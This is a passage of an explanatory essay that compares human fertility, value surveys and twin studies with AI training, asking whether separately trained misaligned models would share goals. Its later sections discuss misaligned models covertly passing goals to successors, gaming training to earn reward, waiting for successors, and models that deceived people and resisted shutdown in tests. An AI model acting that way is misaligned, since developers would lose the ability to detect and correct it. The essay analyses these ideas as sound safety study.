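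Higher status still brings many men more children, contrary to the popular claim, but far fewer than it could. A rich man with two children could usually afford to raise six. The desire for status does seem to be widespread. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research on the wish for respect, admiration and voluntary deference. They found that people watch their standing closely and react strongly to losing it, and that low status tends to harm their well-being. They concluded that the motive is fundamental, based on evidence from men and women of different ages, personalities and cultures.

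People seek respect in different ways. A hunter may get it by sharing meat, a monk by giving up possessions, and a lawyer by making partner. The desire for respect can therefore have very different effects on how many children people have.

### What family size shows about motives

Family sizes vary widely even within one country. The Chilean women had 2.7 children on average, but some had none and one had 13. Hutterites, a Christian group living in farming colonies in North America, averaged more than ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century. Old Order Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jewish women still commonly have six or more. In 2023, a Dutch court barred a sperm donor from donating again after he fathered at least 550 children.

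People who have many children often want them for reasons other than genetic fitness, such as obeying a religious command, pleasing a spouse or enjoying a full house. A sperm donor may want descendants, but he may also want money, attention or the gratitude of childless couples. Someone whose goal was fitness would care about relatedness and about later generations, and a count of children does not show whether anyone does.

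Small families are just as hard to interpret. The United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, while unintended pregnancies are still common in high-fertility countries. A woman with one child may have wanted three but met her partner at 39, and a woman with seven may have had no reliable contraception. Part of the worldwide decline in births came from people avoiding births they had never wanted, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that people want children less.

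The sex of a couple's children is close to random, so how parents respond to it can reveal some of their motives. In *Children and Their Parents' Labor Supply* (1998), Joshua Angrist and William Evans found in American census data that parents whose first two children were the same sex were about 6 percentage points more likely to have a third than parents with one of each. The difference shows that some parents wanted both a son and a daughter. A couple trying only to maximize their descendants would have little reason to stop because they already had one of each.

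To identify most other motives, researchers have to ask people what they want or observe choices in which different motives lead to different actions. The Swedish records can show that parents with small families left fewer descendants, but not whether those parents were thinking of their children's education, their own careers or the price of a larger flat.

### Whether family size is inherited

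If people inherit a tendency to have more children, low fertility may not last, because large families contribute more people to the next generation. Suppose ten couples have 20 children, with five couples having one child each and five having three. The average couple has two children. But 15 of the 20 children grow up in families of three, so the average child comes from a family of

(5 × 1 + 15 × 3)/20 = 2.5 children.

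If children inherit a fifth of their parents' difference from the average, the next generation will have 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1 children per couple. The average rises without anyone changing their mind, and it keeps rising in later generations as long as families still differ and children still take after their parents. If children inherit none of the difference, the average stays at 2.

Genes seem to have some influence on how many children people have. In *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (1999), Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen compared Danish twins born over many decades. They found that genes influenced family size, but how strongly depended on when people were born and on their sex. In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (2015), Felix Tropf and colleagues compared unrelated women in Britain and the Netherlands. Common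 genetic variants accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in how many children the women had.

These genes could affect health, age at marriage, religious feeling or willingness to take risks, and need not directly affect the desire for children. Before reliable contraception, a person who was careless about pregnancy might have had many children. Once contraception lasts for years without attention, having children depends less on carelessness and more on wanting them. That could help explain why the genetic influence changed between generations of Danes.

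Children can also resemble their parents by learning from them, but in the Swedish families the overall resemblance in number of children was weak. Goodman and colleagues compared people from families of seven or more children with people from families of one or two. After adjustment for social position and other differences, those from the large families had only 0.05 standard deviations more children, and the true difference could have been zero. Higher death rates among children from large families hid part of the resemblance, but it was small even allowing for that.

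### Whether low fertility will last

*Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2013) was an early forecast that fertility would recover. Birth rates had recently risen in some rich countries, and the paper proposed that this was the start of a broad increase that would take fertility above replacement. In its model, a sudden change in the environment lowers fertility, then genes associated with larger families gradually become more common. Jason Collins and Lionel Page developed the idea in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future* (2019). The UN had assumed that fertility in rich countries settles around a long-term average. In Collins and Page's model, it rises as larger families make up more of the population, so their forecasts of world population were higher than the UN's.

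So far, fertility has moved the other way. In 2013 the UN expected a world rate of 2.4 births per woman in 2024, but it now estimates that the rate was 2.2. It considers a return to 2.1 within 30 years very unlikely for countries with very low fertility. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) adds that once a country's rate has fallen to 1.5 or less, it has historically stayed low, even where governments paid people to have children. The models are therefore a poor guide to the next few decades, though this does not refute the idea that family size is inherited. Selection may be pushing fertility up slowly while changes in housing, work and dating push it down quickly.

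*Correlations in Fertility across Generations* (2014), by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist, models a population in which people acquire ways of life partly from their parents and partly from others, and some ways of life lead to fewer children. If no new ways of life appear, selection and family tradition gradually increase the share of people whose way of life includes large families, and fertility recovers. If new ways of life that reduce fertility keep spreading fast enough, fertility can stay low.

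Religious groups with large families could bring about a recovery without any genetic change. Their growth depends on how many of their children stay. If couples have six children and half leave the group, three remain to replace two parents, so the group still grows by half each generation. Suppose such a group starts as 1 percent of a population while everyone else shrinks by a quarter each generation. The group's size relative to everyone else doubles each generation, making it a majority in about seven generations, or roughly 200 years. This calculation doesn't add the people who leave to the rest of the population, and it assumes that the group's habits never change. Hutterite families, for example, have become much smaller since the middle of the twentieth century.

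Even a full recovery would not necessarily produce people who care about fitness. Selection could instead favour new proxies for fitness that can lead to more births, such as a stronger desire to hold a baby, greater obedience to religious teaching or a dislike of contraceptives.

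## How much people differ in values: surveys and twin studies

Birth records show how many children people had, but rarely why. Psychologists and economists have asked hundreds of thousands of people what matters to them, and have compared twins to find out why people's values differ.

### A ranking that most countries share

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that serve as people's guiding principles. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he sorted them into ten types: benevolence (caring for people one is close to), universalism (fairness to everyone), self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (excitement), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status, wealth and control over others), security, conformity and tradition.

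Schwartz used 97 samples from 44 countries to test whether these types relate to one another in the same way everywhere. They roughly form a circle, in which neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. Someone who rates conformity highly will usually rate security highly too, but self-direction lower. Much of the difference between people therefore falls along two dimensions: openness to change against keeping things as they are, and concern for others against getting ahead. The pattern fits somewhat less well in less developed societies, according to an earlier finding that Strack and Dobewall took as the starting point for their analysis of surveys from 33 countries.

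Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked whether countries also rank the ten types alike. People rated 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty and wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The main samples were roughly representative of adults in 13 nations, or in one city or region of a nation. Benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism (tied), security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the others, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. The median correlation was 0.92, and the lowest was 0.80, for Chile. Results were similar among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54.

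The main exception was black Africa, where teachers and students put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. African students' ratings correlated on average only 0.73 with the worldwide ranking, but 0.94 with ratings from other African nations. Careless answers would have lowered both figures, so these samples probably shared a different ranking.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common ranking reflects what groups need from their members. A group needs cooperation first and productive work second, and it must allow people some pleasure or they will stop contributing. Parents and teachers encourage values accordingly. This is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi say they have no definitive evidence for it. If upbringing does produce the ranking, it does so early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children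 aged seven to eleven, from six countries, already ranked values much as adults do.

Individuals can disagree a lot about values even when national averages are highly correlated. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) reports averages and standard deviations for German families, who read descriptions of people and rated how much they resembled each one on a scale from 1 to 6. The mothers' average for benevolence was 2.2 points above their average for power, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.70. If the ratings follow a bell curve, more than 95 percent of these mothers put benevolence above power. But their averages for self-direction and security were only 0.05 points apart, with a similar spread, so barely more than half put self-direction above security. The mothers largely agreed about which values ranked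 highest and lowest, but disagreed about the order of those in the middle.

Some disagreement also comes from age. The children in these families rated hedonism about a point higher than their mothers did. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) charts such differences among 80,814 people. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, describes the usual pattern, in which young people care more about excitement, pleasure and achievement, and older people more about security, tradition and harmony. A student whose values differ from a pensioner's may therefore come to share them with age.

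### Differences between and within countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people's values depend on the country they live in. They used three datasets: 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value shared within cultures but not across them.

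Economists have measured narrower preferences, including patience and willingness to take risks. The Global Preference Survey, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together contain around 90 percent of the world's population. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to imagine choosing between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. The later payment went up in the next question if they chose the money today, and down if they chose to wait. Five such questions narrowed down how much extra they wanted for waiting. A similar series of choices between a sure sum and a coin toss measured willingness to take risks.

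To measure altruism, the team asked people how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or a comparable sum in local currency, they would donate. Other questions covered returning favours (positive reciprocity), punishing unfair treatment (negative reciprocity) and trust. The choices were hypothetical, but the team had picked most of the questions because they best predicted behaviour in experiments with real stakes.

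Falk and colleagues then divided the variation in each preference into differences between countries' averages and differences between people in the same country.

| Preference | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5 percent | 86.5 percent |
| Altruism | 12.3 percent | 87.7 percent |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0 percent | 88.0 percent |
| Risk taking | 9.0 percent | 91.0 percent |
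| Trust | 8.2 percent | 91.8 percent |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0 percent | 93.0 percent |

For each preference, about four in five pairs of countries differed by more than chance would easily explain, but their populations still overlapped a great deal. Average patience in the United States, Canada and Australia was 0.94 standard deviations above the South American average. If patience follows a bell curve within each country, a random person from a typical South American country would be more patient than a random person from one of those three about a quarter of the time.

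The within-country figures are somewhat too high because they include variation caused by misunderstood questions, passing moods and hasty answers. If 40 of the 86.5 percentage points for patience were noise of this kind, only 60 points of the total variation would be real. Differences between countries would account for 13.5 of those 60 points, or 22.5 percent, and the other 77.5 percent would still lie within countries.

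Newer figures from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 87,882 people in 59 countries, show that the share of variation explained by country depends on the subject. Country accounted for an average of 31 percent of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26 percent for religion, but only 9 percent for science and technology. It made very little difference to how important people said their family was, since people in most places value their families.

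A small difference between countries can mean that people everywhere agree, as they do about family, or that every country contains the same mix of opposing views. The percentages alone don't show which is true. For example, if half the people in every country held one extreme view and half held the opposite, the countries would not differ.

Many differences between individuals' values last over time. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026), a four-year study, reports an average correlation of 0.66 between the same adolescent's value ratings at different times. Part of that correlation reflects a ranking most people share, since almost everyone puts benevolence above power, for example. When the researchers looked only at how each adolescent differed from the typical pattern, the correlation was 0.45, so the adolescents' individual priorities were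 somewhat stable.

### How twin studies divide the variation

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if genes affect a value, identical twins should resemble each other more in that value than fraternal twins do.

The simplest version of the method splits the differences between people into three shares. G is the genetic share, or heritability. C is the share from surroundings that make twins in the same family alike, such as their parents' income or religion. E is everything else, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of G and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of G and all of C:

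identical twins' correlation = G + C

fraternal twins' correlation = G/2 + C.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves G/2, so G is twice the difference between the correlations. E, which covers whatever keeps identical twins from matching perfectly, is 1 minus their correlation.

Kandler and colleagues studied 399 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven. For self-direction, the correlation was 0.38 among identical twins and 0.19 among fraternal twins of the same sex. This gives

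G = 2 × (0.38 − 0.19) = 0.38, C = 0.38 − 0.38 = 0, and E = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

If the fraternal twins had also correlated at 0.38, G would be 0 and C would be 0.38, because extra genetic similarity would have made no difference.

These estimates are imprecise. With only 138 identical pairs and 132 same-sex fraternal pairs, sampling error alone means the true value of G for self-direction could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. The formula can also give impossible values. For benevolence, the correlations were 0.50 for identical twins and 0.17 for fraternal twins, which would make G 0.66 and C −0.16. One possible reason is that some genes have an effect only in particular combinations, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins usually don't.

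The method also assumes that growing up together makes both kinds of twins equally alike. If people treat identical twins more similarly because they look the same, G will come out too high. If people marry partners with similar values, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes, and G will come out too low.

Kandler and colleagues therefore added 388 mothers, 249 fathers and opposite-sex twins, and fitted a fuller model. Averaged over eight values, genes accounted for 26 percent of the variation, and influences that twins did not share accounted for 65 percent. Correcting for unreliable answers changed these figures to 37 and 50 percent. Before correction, heritability ranged from zero for security to 47 percent for achievement. Children resembled their parents only modestly, and mostly for genetic reasons.

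*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found statistically significant heritabilities from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. This range leaves out estimates too close to zero to be significant, so it makes values look more heritable than the full set of results would. The family environment generally had weaker effects than genes, and influences that twins did not share contributed to every value.

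Moral opinions also appear to be partly heritable. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes an Australian study of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins. Heritability was 58 percent for the view that one should promote everyone's well-being impartially, and 42 percent for willingness to harm someone for a greater good. In a newer study of twins and their families, which PsyPost also reported, the family environment shaped authoritarian attitudes more than the wish for some groups to dominate others. The researchers suggest that authoritarian attitudes affect household rules and the choice of a spouse, whereas views about rival groups come up less at home.

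### What differences between identical twins show

In the German study, identical twins' correlations ranged from 0.19 for security to 0.50 for benevolence. The correlation for self-direction was 0.38, so if a child values self-direction one standard deviation more than average, their identical twin will on average value it only 0.38 standard deviations more than average. The twins end up with noticeably different priorities even though they have the same genes, age, parents and home.

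Part of that gap is measurement error. The study measured self-direction with four questions, and children's answers to them were not very consistent with one another. In the fuller model, influences that twins did not share accounted for 56 percent of the variation in self-direction, but only 31 percent after correction for unreliable answers. For benevolence, the figure fell from 57 to 41 percent.

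The remaining differences have many possible causes. Twins have different friends, teachers and illnesses, and they may react differently to the same parental rule. In the E-Risk study, which followed 2,232 British twins from birth, researchers compared identical twins whose mothers had shown one of them more affection when the twins were between five and ten. At 18, that twin was on average more open, conscientious and agreeable. Chance events in early development may also contribute, as they may have among the cloned fish in identical tanks.

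Twins with the same genes and the same home can still differ in their values, much as training runs with different random seeds can produce different models. But correlations between twins do not measure how much of their motivation is the same. Twins who differ in how much they value self-direction both value it to some extent, and they both like sugar and want friends.

### Why heritability says nothing about drives everyone has

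Twin studies cannot detect a genetic effect that is the same in everyone, because a correlation depends only on how far each person is from the group's average. If every child in the German study had valued benevolence one point more, each child's distance from the average would be the same, and so would the twins' correlations and the estimate of heritability. This would be true even if genes had caused the whole increase.

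A heritability of 40 percent therefore describes differences in benevolence within one population, surveyed with one set of questions. It does not mean that genes supply 40 percent of someone's benevolence and upbringing the rest. If schools started treating all children alike, the environment would cause fewer differences and heritability would rise, even though nobody's genes had changed. A drive that everyone had to the same degree would have no heritability to measure, like the number of legs in Tooby and Cosmides's example.

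Heritability is also not evidence that selection favoured a trait. According to The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, even differences in how much people use mobile phones are partly heritable.

### What people's answers leave out

Power ranked last almost everywhere in Schwartz's surveys, which seems to conflict with Anderson, Hildreth and Howland's conclusion that the desire for status is fundamental. Definitions explain part of the conflict. Schwartz's power values combine prestige with wealth and control over others, and one item in the German study describes a person who wants to be in charge and tell people what to do. Many people want to keep their colleagues' respect without wanting to tell them what to do.

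People may also understate how much they care about power. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings predict behaviour, including votes, choice of occupation and cooperation in experiments, and that in Finland and Israel, people who generally tried to make a good impression did not give systematically different ratings. This is good evidence that differences in the ratings are meaningful, but weaker evidence for the ranking itself. If everyone understated their wish for power by two points, the ratings would predict behaviour just as well, but power would still be rated two points too low in every country.

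The surveys also measure guiding principles, which differ from drives. A man may value self-discipline highly because he often overeats. If Schwartz and Bardi's explanation is right, the common ranking partly reflects what societies teach people to admire, and societies have little need to teach people to want food or sex.

Comparisons between countries bring further problems. Translators checked each of the 39 language versions of Schwartz's questionnaire by translating it back, but rating abstract words on a nine-point scale is an odd task for people with little schooling. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, people's answers did not clearly separate several of the ten types of value. People may also judge themselves against their neighbours, so a fairly generous person in a very generous village reports being stingy. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this and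 concluded that it did not explain their results.

Survey questions that seem to be about the same thing can rank countries very differently. The World Values Survey includes a question about whether children should learn thrift, which sounds close to patience. Falk and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between countries' rankings on that question and their rankings on the researchers' own measure of patience. The corresponding correlations were 0.20 for altruism and 0.49 for trust. A claim that one nation is more patient than another may therefore depend on which question is used.

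The choice of questions also makes people look more different than they are. Researchers who study differences have little use for a question that everyone answers the same way, so they rarely ask whether people want to stay alive or avoid being burned. Nobody has a complete list of human motives from which to draw a fair sample. Even with such a list, there is no common unit for weighing a shared dislike of pain against a disagreement about tradition, so a claim like "people are 80 percent alike in their values" has no clear meaning.

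### Patience, altruism and fitness

These surveys measure what people care about, or are willing to say they care about. They don't measure departures from fitness, because a rating doesn't show how many descendants someone would leave if they cared about something more or less.

Most of these preferences could either raise or lower genetic fitness. Patience can help a farmer save enough seed for spring and feed more children, but it may also lead a student to postpone having children for a better career and end up with fewer. Giving money to a sister's children can raise inclusive fitness, while giving it to strangers abroad usually lowers it unless the gift improves the donor's reputation. The survey's donation question does not specify who would benefit. Falk and colleagues found that people who take more risks are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, but the combined effect on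 family size is not obvious.

The earlier formula for splitting a departure into a shared part and an individual part can't be used without a best value to compare people with. Falk and colleagues put every preference on a scale where the average person in the world scores 0 and the variance is 1. Suppose the best level of patience for fitness is t on this scale for everyone. The average squared gap between people's patience and t is then t² + 1, where t² is the shared part and 1 is the individual part.

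| Best level of patience (t) | Systematic part | Idiosyncratic part | Share that is systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 90 percent |

The same 80,000 sets of answers are consistent with every row. Nobody knows t, and it probably varies with circumstances, because the amount of patience that suits a farmer with seed to store may be wrong for a 38-year-old woman deciding whether to wait another year before having a child.

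## What in AI training corresponds to a person or a species

People share basic drives but differ in how much weight they give each one. What this suggests about AI models depends on what in AI training corresponds to a person. Writers have proposed at least three answers, and each leads to a different prediction about whether models would share misaligned goals.

| Evolution corresponds to | A person corresponds to | Prediction |
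|---|---|---|
| One training run | A variant of one finished model | Variants of one model share drives, but other runs may not |
| The design of a training set-up | A separate run of that set-up | Runs share goals where their rewards and data agree |
| The AI research field | One of the many models the field produces | Models share goals as far as developers share methods |

### A species as the product of one run

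The traditional warning treats all of human evolution as a single training run, the human brain as the finished model, and individual people as slightly different copies of that model in different surroundings.

Humanity is then a single sample, no matter how many people like sweetness, because they all inherited the liking from the same ancestors. Similarly, a million copies of one AI model would agree with one another, but their agreement would not be evidence about a second model trained from scratch.

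Suppose a training run could produce any of 20 proxies. One hypothesis is that all runs produce the same proxy, though nobody knows in advance which. The other is that each run produces one at random. If we observe only one run and it produces a liking for sweetness, that result had a 1 in 20 chance under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. If a second, independent run also produces a liking for sweetness, the match was certain under the first hypothesis but had a 1 in 20 chance under the second. Someone who started with even odds should now give the first hypothesis a probability of 20/21, or about 95 percent.

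A second evolutionary lineage is therefore more informative than any number of extra people. The birds that independently regained a taste for sugar are the closest thing to one.

Even a single sample can show that a process that selects strongly for one thing may produce a mind that wants another. If people had turned out to care mainly about fitness, AI developers would have had some reason for comfort, so the fact that people don't should be some reason for concern. But this is evidence about whether a training run goes wrong, and two runs could go wrong in different ways.

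If this comparison holds, versions of one model adapted for a bank, a hospital and a video game should keep the same underlying drives and differ in emphasis, as people do.

### A lifetime as one run

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that a training run corresponds to one human lifetime. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the failure he predicted in 2022.) Brains do most of their learning during life. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one. Nearly everything the brain learned disappears at death, apart from what culture passes on.

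In this comparison, the genome corresponds to the training set-up and a person's experiences to the training data. The genome determines the brain's initial wiring, how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, such as the taste of sugar. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has defended a similar comparison.

In the usual account of why people like ice cream, evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. Pope objects that nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment. An ancient forager and a modern office worker are two training runs of nearly the same set-up on different data, so their different behavior is unsurprising. Pope concludes that people's departures from genetic fitness provide no evidence about how badly AI models will misgeneralize.

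The comparison does predict, however, that training runs with the same set-up will produce the same basic drives, because they have the same sources of reward. More specific values should vary with the data. The surveys and twin studies found roughly this pattern in people, and even identical twins who grew up together had only moderately similar values.

Two AI training runs that differ only in their random seed would probably differ less than twins do, because twins have different experiences, while a developer can give both runs exactly the same data. Models from different companies are harder to match to a person or a species. They learn from much of the same public text, but their developers use different rewards, so they could differ in ways that two people with the same innate drives would not.

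The comparison also changes what counts as a wrong goal. If each lifetime is a training run, the pleasure of sweetness is part of the reward. People share it because it is innate, so it is little evidence about whether separate runs would *learn* the same wrong goal. More relevant evidence is what people come to want because it accompanied innate rewards.

Money is an example of a learned goal. Nobody is born wanting banknotes, but most people who grow up using money come to want it, and a miser may hoard it without ever spending it on anything enjoyable. Far fewer people come to want rare stamps, because almost everyone gets food, comfort and respect from money but only a few get such rewards from stamps. Learned goals should therefore be systematic when they are linked to reward in nearly everyone's experience, much as Ngo and colleagues expect of AI models.

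Pope thinks that current models get their values much more from their data than from their design. He expects, for example, that replacing Adam, a common rule for adjusting a model's weights, with a newer rule called LION would have very little effect on how nice a language model is. If Pope is right, companies with similar data and rewards would get models with similar values even if the models' designs differed. He doesn't support this with an experiment that varies design and data separately.

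One critic found Pope's account less reassuring than it sounds, because if values depend so heavily on the data and conditions of each run, they could change whenever developers train a more capable model with new data and methods. A model's successor two years later might then have a different goal, even if two runs from the same month had the same one.

### Evolution as the AI research field

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell prefers a larger-scale comparison, between the evolution of brains and the development of AI technology. A genome compactly describes a brain's initial wiring and way of learning, and the program that sets up a training run does the same for an AI model. Researchers try many such programs, copy the parts that work and abandon the rest.

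Ideas recombine more freely than genes. A child gets its genes from two parents, but a new experiment can draw on many earlier papers, and researchers choose which ideas to combine. Cannell sees this mainly as a huge increase in speed.

The way laboratories share training methods could also affect how similar their models are. Tooby and Cosmides argued that sex keeps complex mechanisms alike because each parent's genes have to work with a partner's. Laboratories are under less pressure of this kind, since one can use an unusual method for years without combining it with anyone else's. But they read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and imitate successful products. If a standard method tends to produce a particular wrong goal, imitation could spread that goal throughout the field.

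Cannell argues that evolution aligned humanity as a whole, so the AI field may succeed in aligning AI systems as a whole. His argument depends on measuring evolution's success by population size, which is disputed.

TekhneMakre raised a different problem, timing. AI developers keep results they like and patch the ones they dislike. If they could continue indefinitely, the patches might add up to what people really want. But this process can produce a very powerful system long before the patching is complete. Given enough time, evolution might also have produced people who deliberately pursued fitness, but humans became powerful first.

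### Training as selective breeding

A 2026 proposal compares AI training to the breeding of dogs from wolves. Breeders control the animals' surroundings and choose which ones reproduce, much as developers choose a model's training text and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a stronger hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

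The proposal argues that developers are better placed than breeders because AI training can adjust every weight after each example, while breeders have to wait for a useful mutation. It also considers developers better placed than parents. A child's brain may reward cruelty or cheating even if the parents disapprove, but according to the proposal, developers have complete control over what they reward.

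That claim is too strong. Developers choose a procedure for giving rewards, but not everything the procedure ends up encouraging. The proposal's own example is a chatbot that learns to confirm users' delusions because its training rewards it for being enjoyable to talk to.

A trait can spread even if the reward does not depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. One demonstration used a very simple agent, a table of probabilities for choosing each action. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the actions, and some actions were given a trait that correlated with that quality. Reinforcement learning made the trait more common when its correlation with reward was positive and less common when it was negative.

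The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model gives accurate answers half the time and inaccurate ones half the time. Sixty percent of the accurate answers sound confident, against 40 percent of the inaccurate ones, so half of all answers sound confident. Training then rewards only accuracy, until 75 percent of answers are accurate. The share that sound confident is now

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55.

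The share of answers that sound confident has risen from 50 to 55 percent, although nobody rewarded confidence. The Price equation gives the same increase. Accurate answers became 1.5 times as common and inaccurate ones half as common, and the covariance between these multipliers and sounding confident is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Whether models would share such a side effect depends on where the correlation comes from. If confidence accompanies accuracy in most human writing, developers who reward accuracy will all tend to get confident models. If the two occur together only in one company's training exercises, that company's model may be the only one affected.

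Another critic objected that breeders can observe dogs in the kind of surroundings where they will live, while a powerful AI system might have options that no test could convincingly offer. It would be equally hard to learn what someone would do as emperor of the galaxy by telling them they had just been crowned.

### Why models might share a wrong goal

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, has given four reasons for expecting misaligned models to have similar goals. He thinks the goals might look random to people but should not differ much from one training run to the next.

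Copying is one way that AI systems can end up with the same goals. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and many other companies will pay to use it instead of training their own. The copies have the same weights and therefore the same goals.

Models also help build later models. A misaligned model that writes training data or code for its successor could try to pass on its goal. To succeed, it would have to know how its changes would affect the successor's goals, and its developers would have to miss what it was doing.

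Developers also make new models by fine-tuning old ones, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples. Hubinger expects fine-tuning to mostly preserve a misaligned goal. He argues that once a model can do many tasks, a little more training determines which task it does without changing its underlying goal.

Finally, similar training should favour similar proxies even in models trained from scratch. A learning process may tend toward goals that are simple or quick to compute, and it would do so in every run.

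Only this last reason applies to models with no common ancestor. Copying, influence over successors and fine-tuning make models alike through common descent, which also makes people alike. These processes could lead nearly all the models in use to share a goal, even if independent training runs would have produced very different goals.

Other researchers disputed each step. One agreed that developers would use similar algorithms but expected them to fine-tune on very different data for different tasks. He saw no reason for misaligned goals to match, and thought it misleading to call AI systems "homogeneous" without saying in what respect. Another expected similar learning algorithms but different trained models. This researcher argued that someone will train another powerful model from scratch after seeing that it can be done, however expensive the first one is, and that fine-tuning might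 change a model more than Hubinger assumes. A company that is behind might also skip safety work that its rival paid for.

Both sides found support in the history of technology. In the Second World War, the German Messerschmitt 109, the British Spitfire and the Japanese Zero were all metal monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. Rivals with the same problem had arrived at much the same design. But the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work, and both did. AI developers who are unsure how to align a model may also try several methods. Even similar designs don't guarantee similar aims, since the pilots of those fighter planes fought on opposite sides.

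### Why goals might scatter

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that training eventually can no longer select a model's goal. A very capable model will try to earn high reward whatever it ultimately wants, because training would change it if it earned low reward. A model that wants to cure disease and one that wants to fill the galaxy with staples would then behave equally well in training and earn the same reward, so training could not favour either.

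That would not make the final goal random, because other parts of the process could still determine it. A model may have learned its goal earlier, when it was less capable and its goal still affected its reward. The essay responds that a model's goals need not settle as soon as it can pursue reward strategically. Further training keeps changing the model's internal organization and may shift its goals to a different part of the model. But if those changes tend in the same direction, perhaps toward simpler goals, they could make the goals of separate runs more alike. Evolution has produced shared outcomes without selecting for them, as when separate lineages of meat-eating mammals lost the sweet receptor.

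If Pope is right that data matter much more than design, the earlier proposal to change each new model's structure and random seed would do little to make the models' goals differ. Developers would have to vary the data and rewards instead. That would be more expensive, and developers generally want to keep the data that produced their best model.

A model might also use its own goal to estimate how likely its successor is to share that goal. A model whose goal is to get as much energy and computing power as possible may reason that many training runs would lead to the same goal. A model whose overriding goal is the welfare of chimpanzees has more reason to think its goal is unusual. The first model would then be more willing to wait for a successor, even if both models came from the same kind of training.

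### What models learn from human writing

Language models from different companies all begin by learning to predict human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this could make their motives more human. To predict the text, a model has to learn early on what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. These concepts are available when later training shapes what the model pursues.

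A developer who wants an honest model can at least start with one that represents honesty. Natural selection could not build on a concept of inclusive fitness in the same way, because people lacked that concept until recently.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without caring about it. He also thinks it plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be quite strange if people understood how the models make decisions. Researchers who look inside models have often found concepts that people recognize, but they may be more likely to find those they recognize.

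Carlsmith's other evidence is how models have misbehaved. They have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task, being helpful or acting out a human-like character. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he added that this could change fast.

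If Carlsmith is right, human writing gives separately trained models something in common, but not necessarily the same goal. Human writing portrays many kinds of people, including selfless, dishonest and bored ones, and a model learns to imitate all of them. Later training could bring out one character in one company's model and a different character in another's. The models would then share the same motives but differ in how strong each motive is, as people do.

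Carlsmith thinks a model can be safe without being human-like. An image classifier may recognize cats in a very inhuman way and still be reliable enough to use. A model with odd motives could also be safe if it reliably refused to seize power in the situations it actually faced. But strange motives would make those refusals harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in systems smarter than people.

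### Whether many misaligned agents cancel out

Cannell claims that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned. This can be true if the members' errors point in different directions and the outcome reflects their average.

The earlier formula split the average squared gap from a target into the average gap squared plus the variance. Now suppose that N agents, drawn independently from a large population, jointly determine an outcome by averaging what each one wants. The expected squared gap between the outcome and the target is

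(average gap)² + variance/N.

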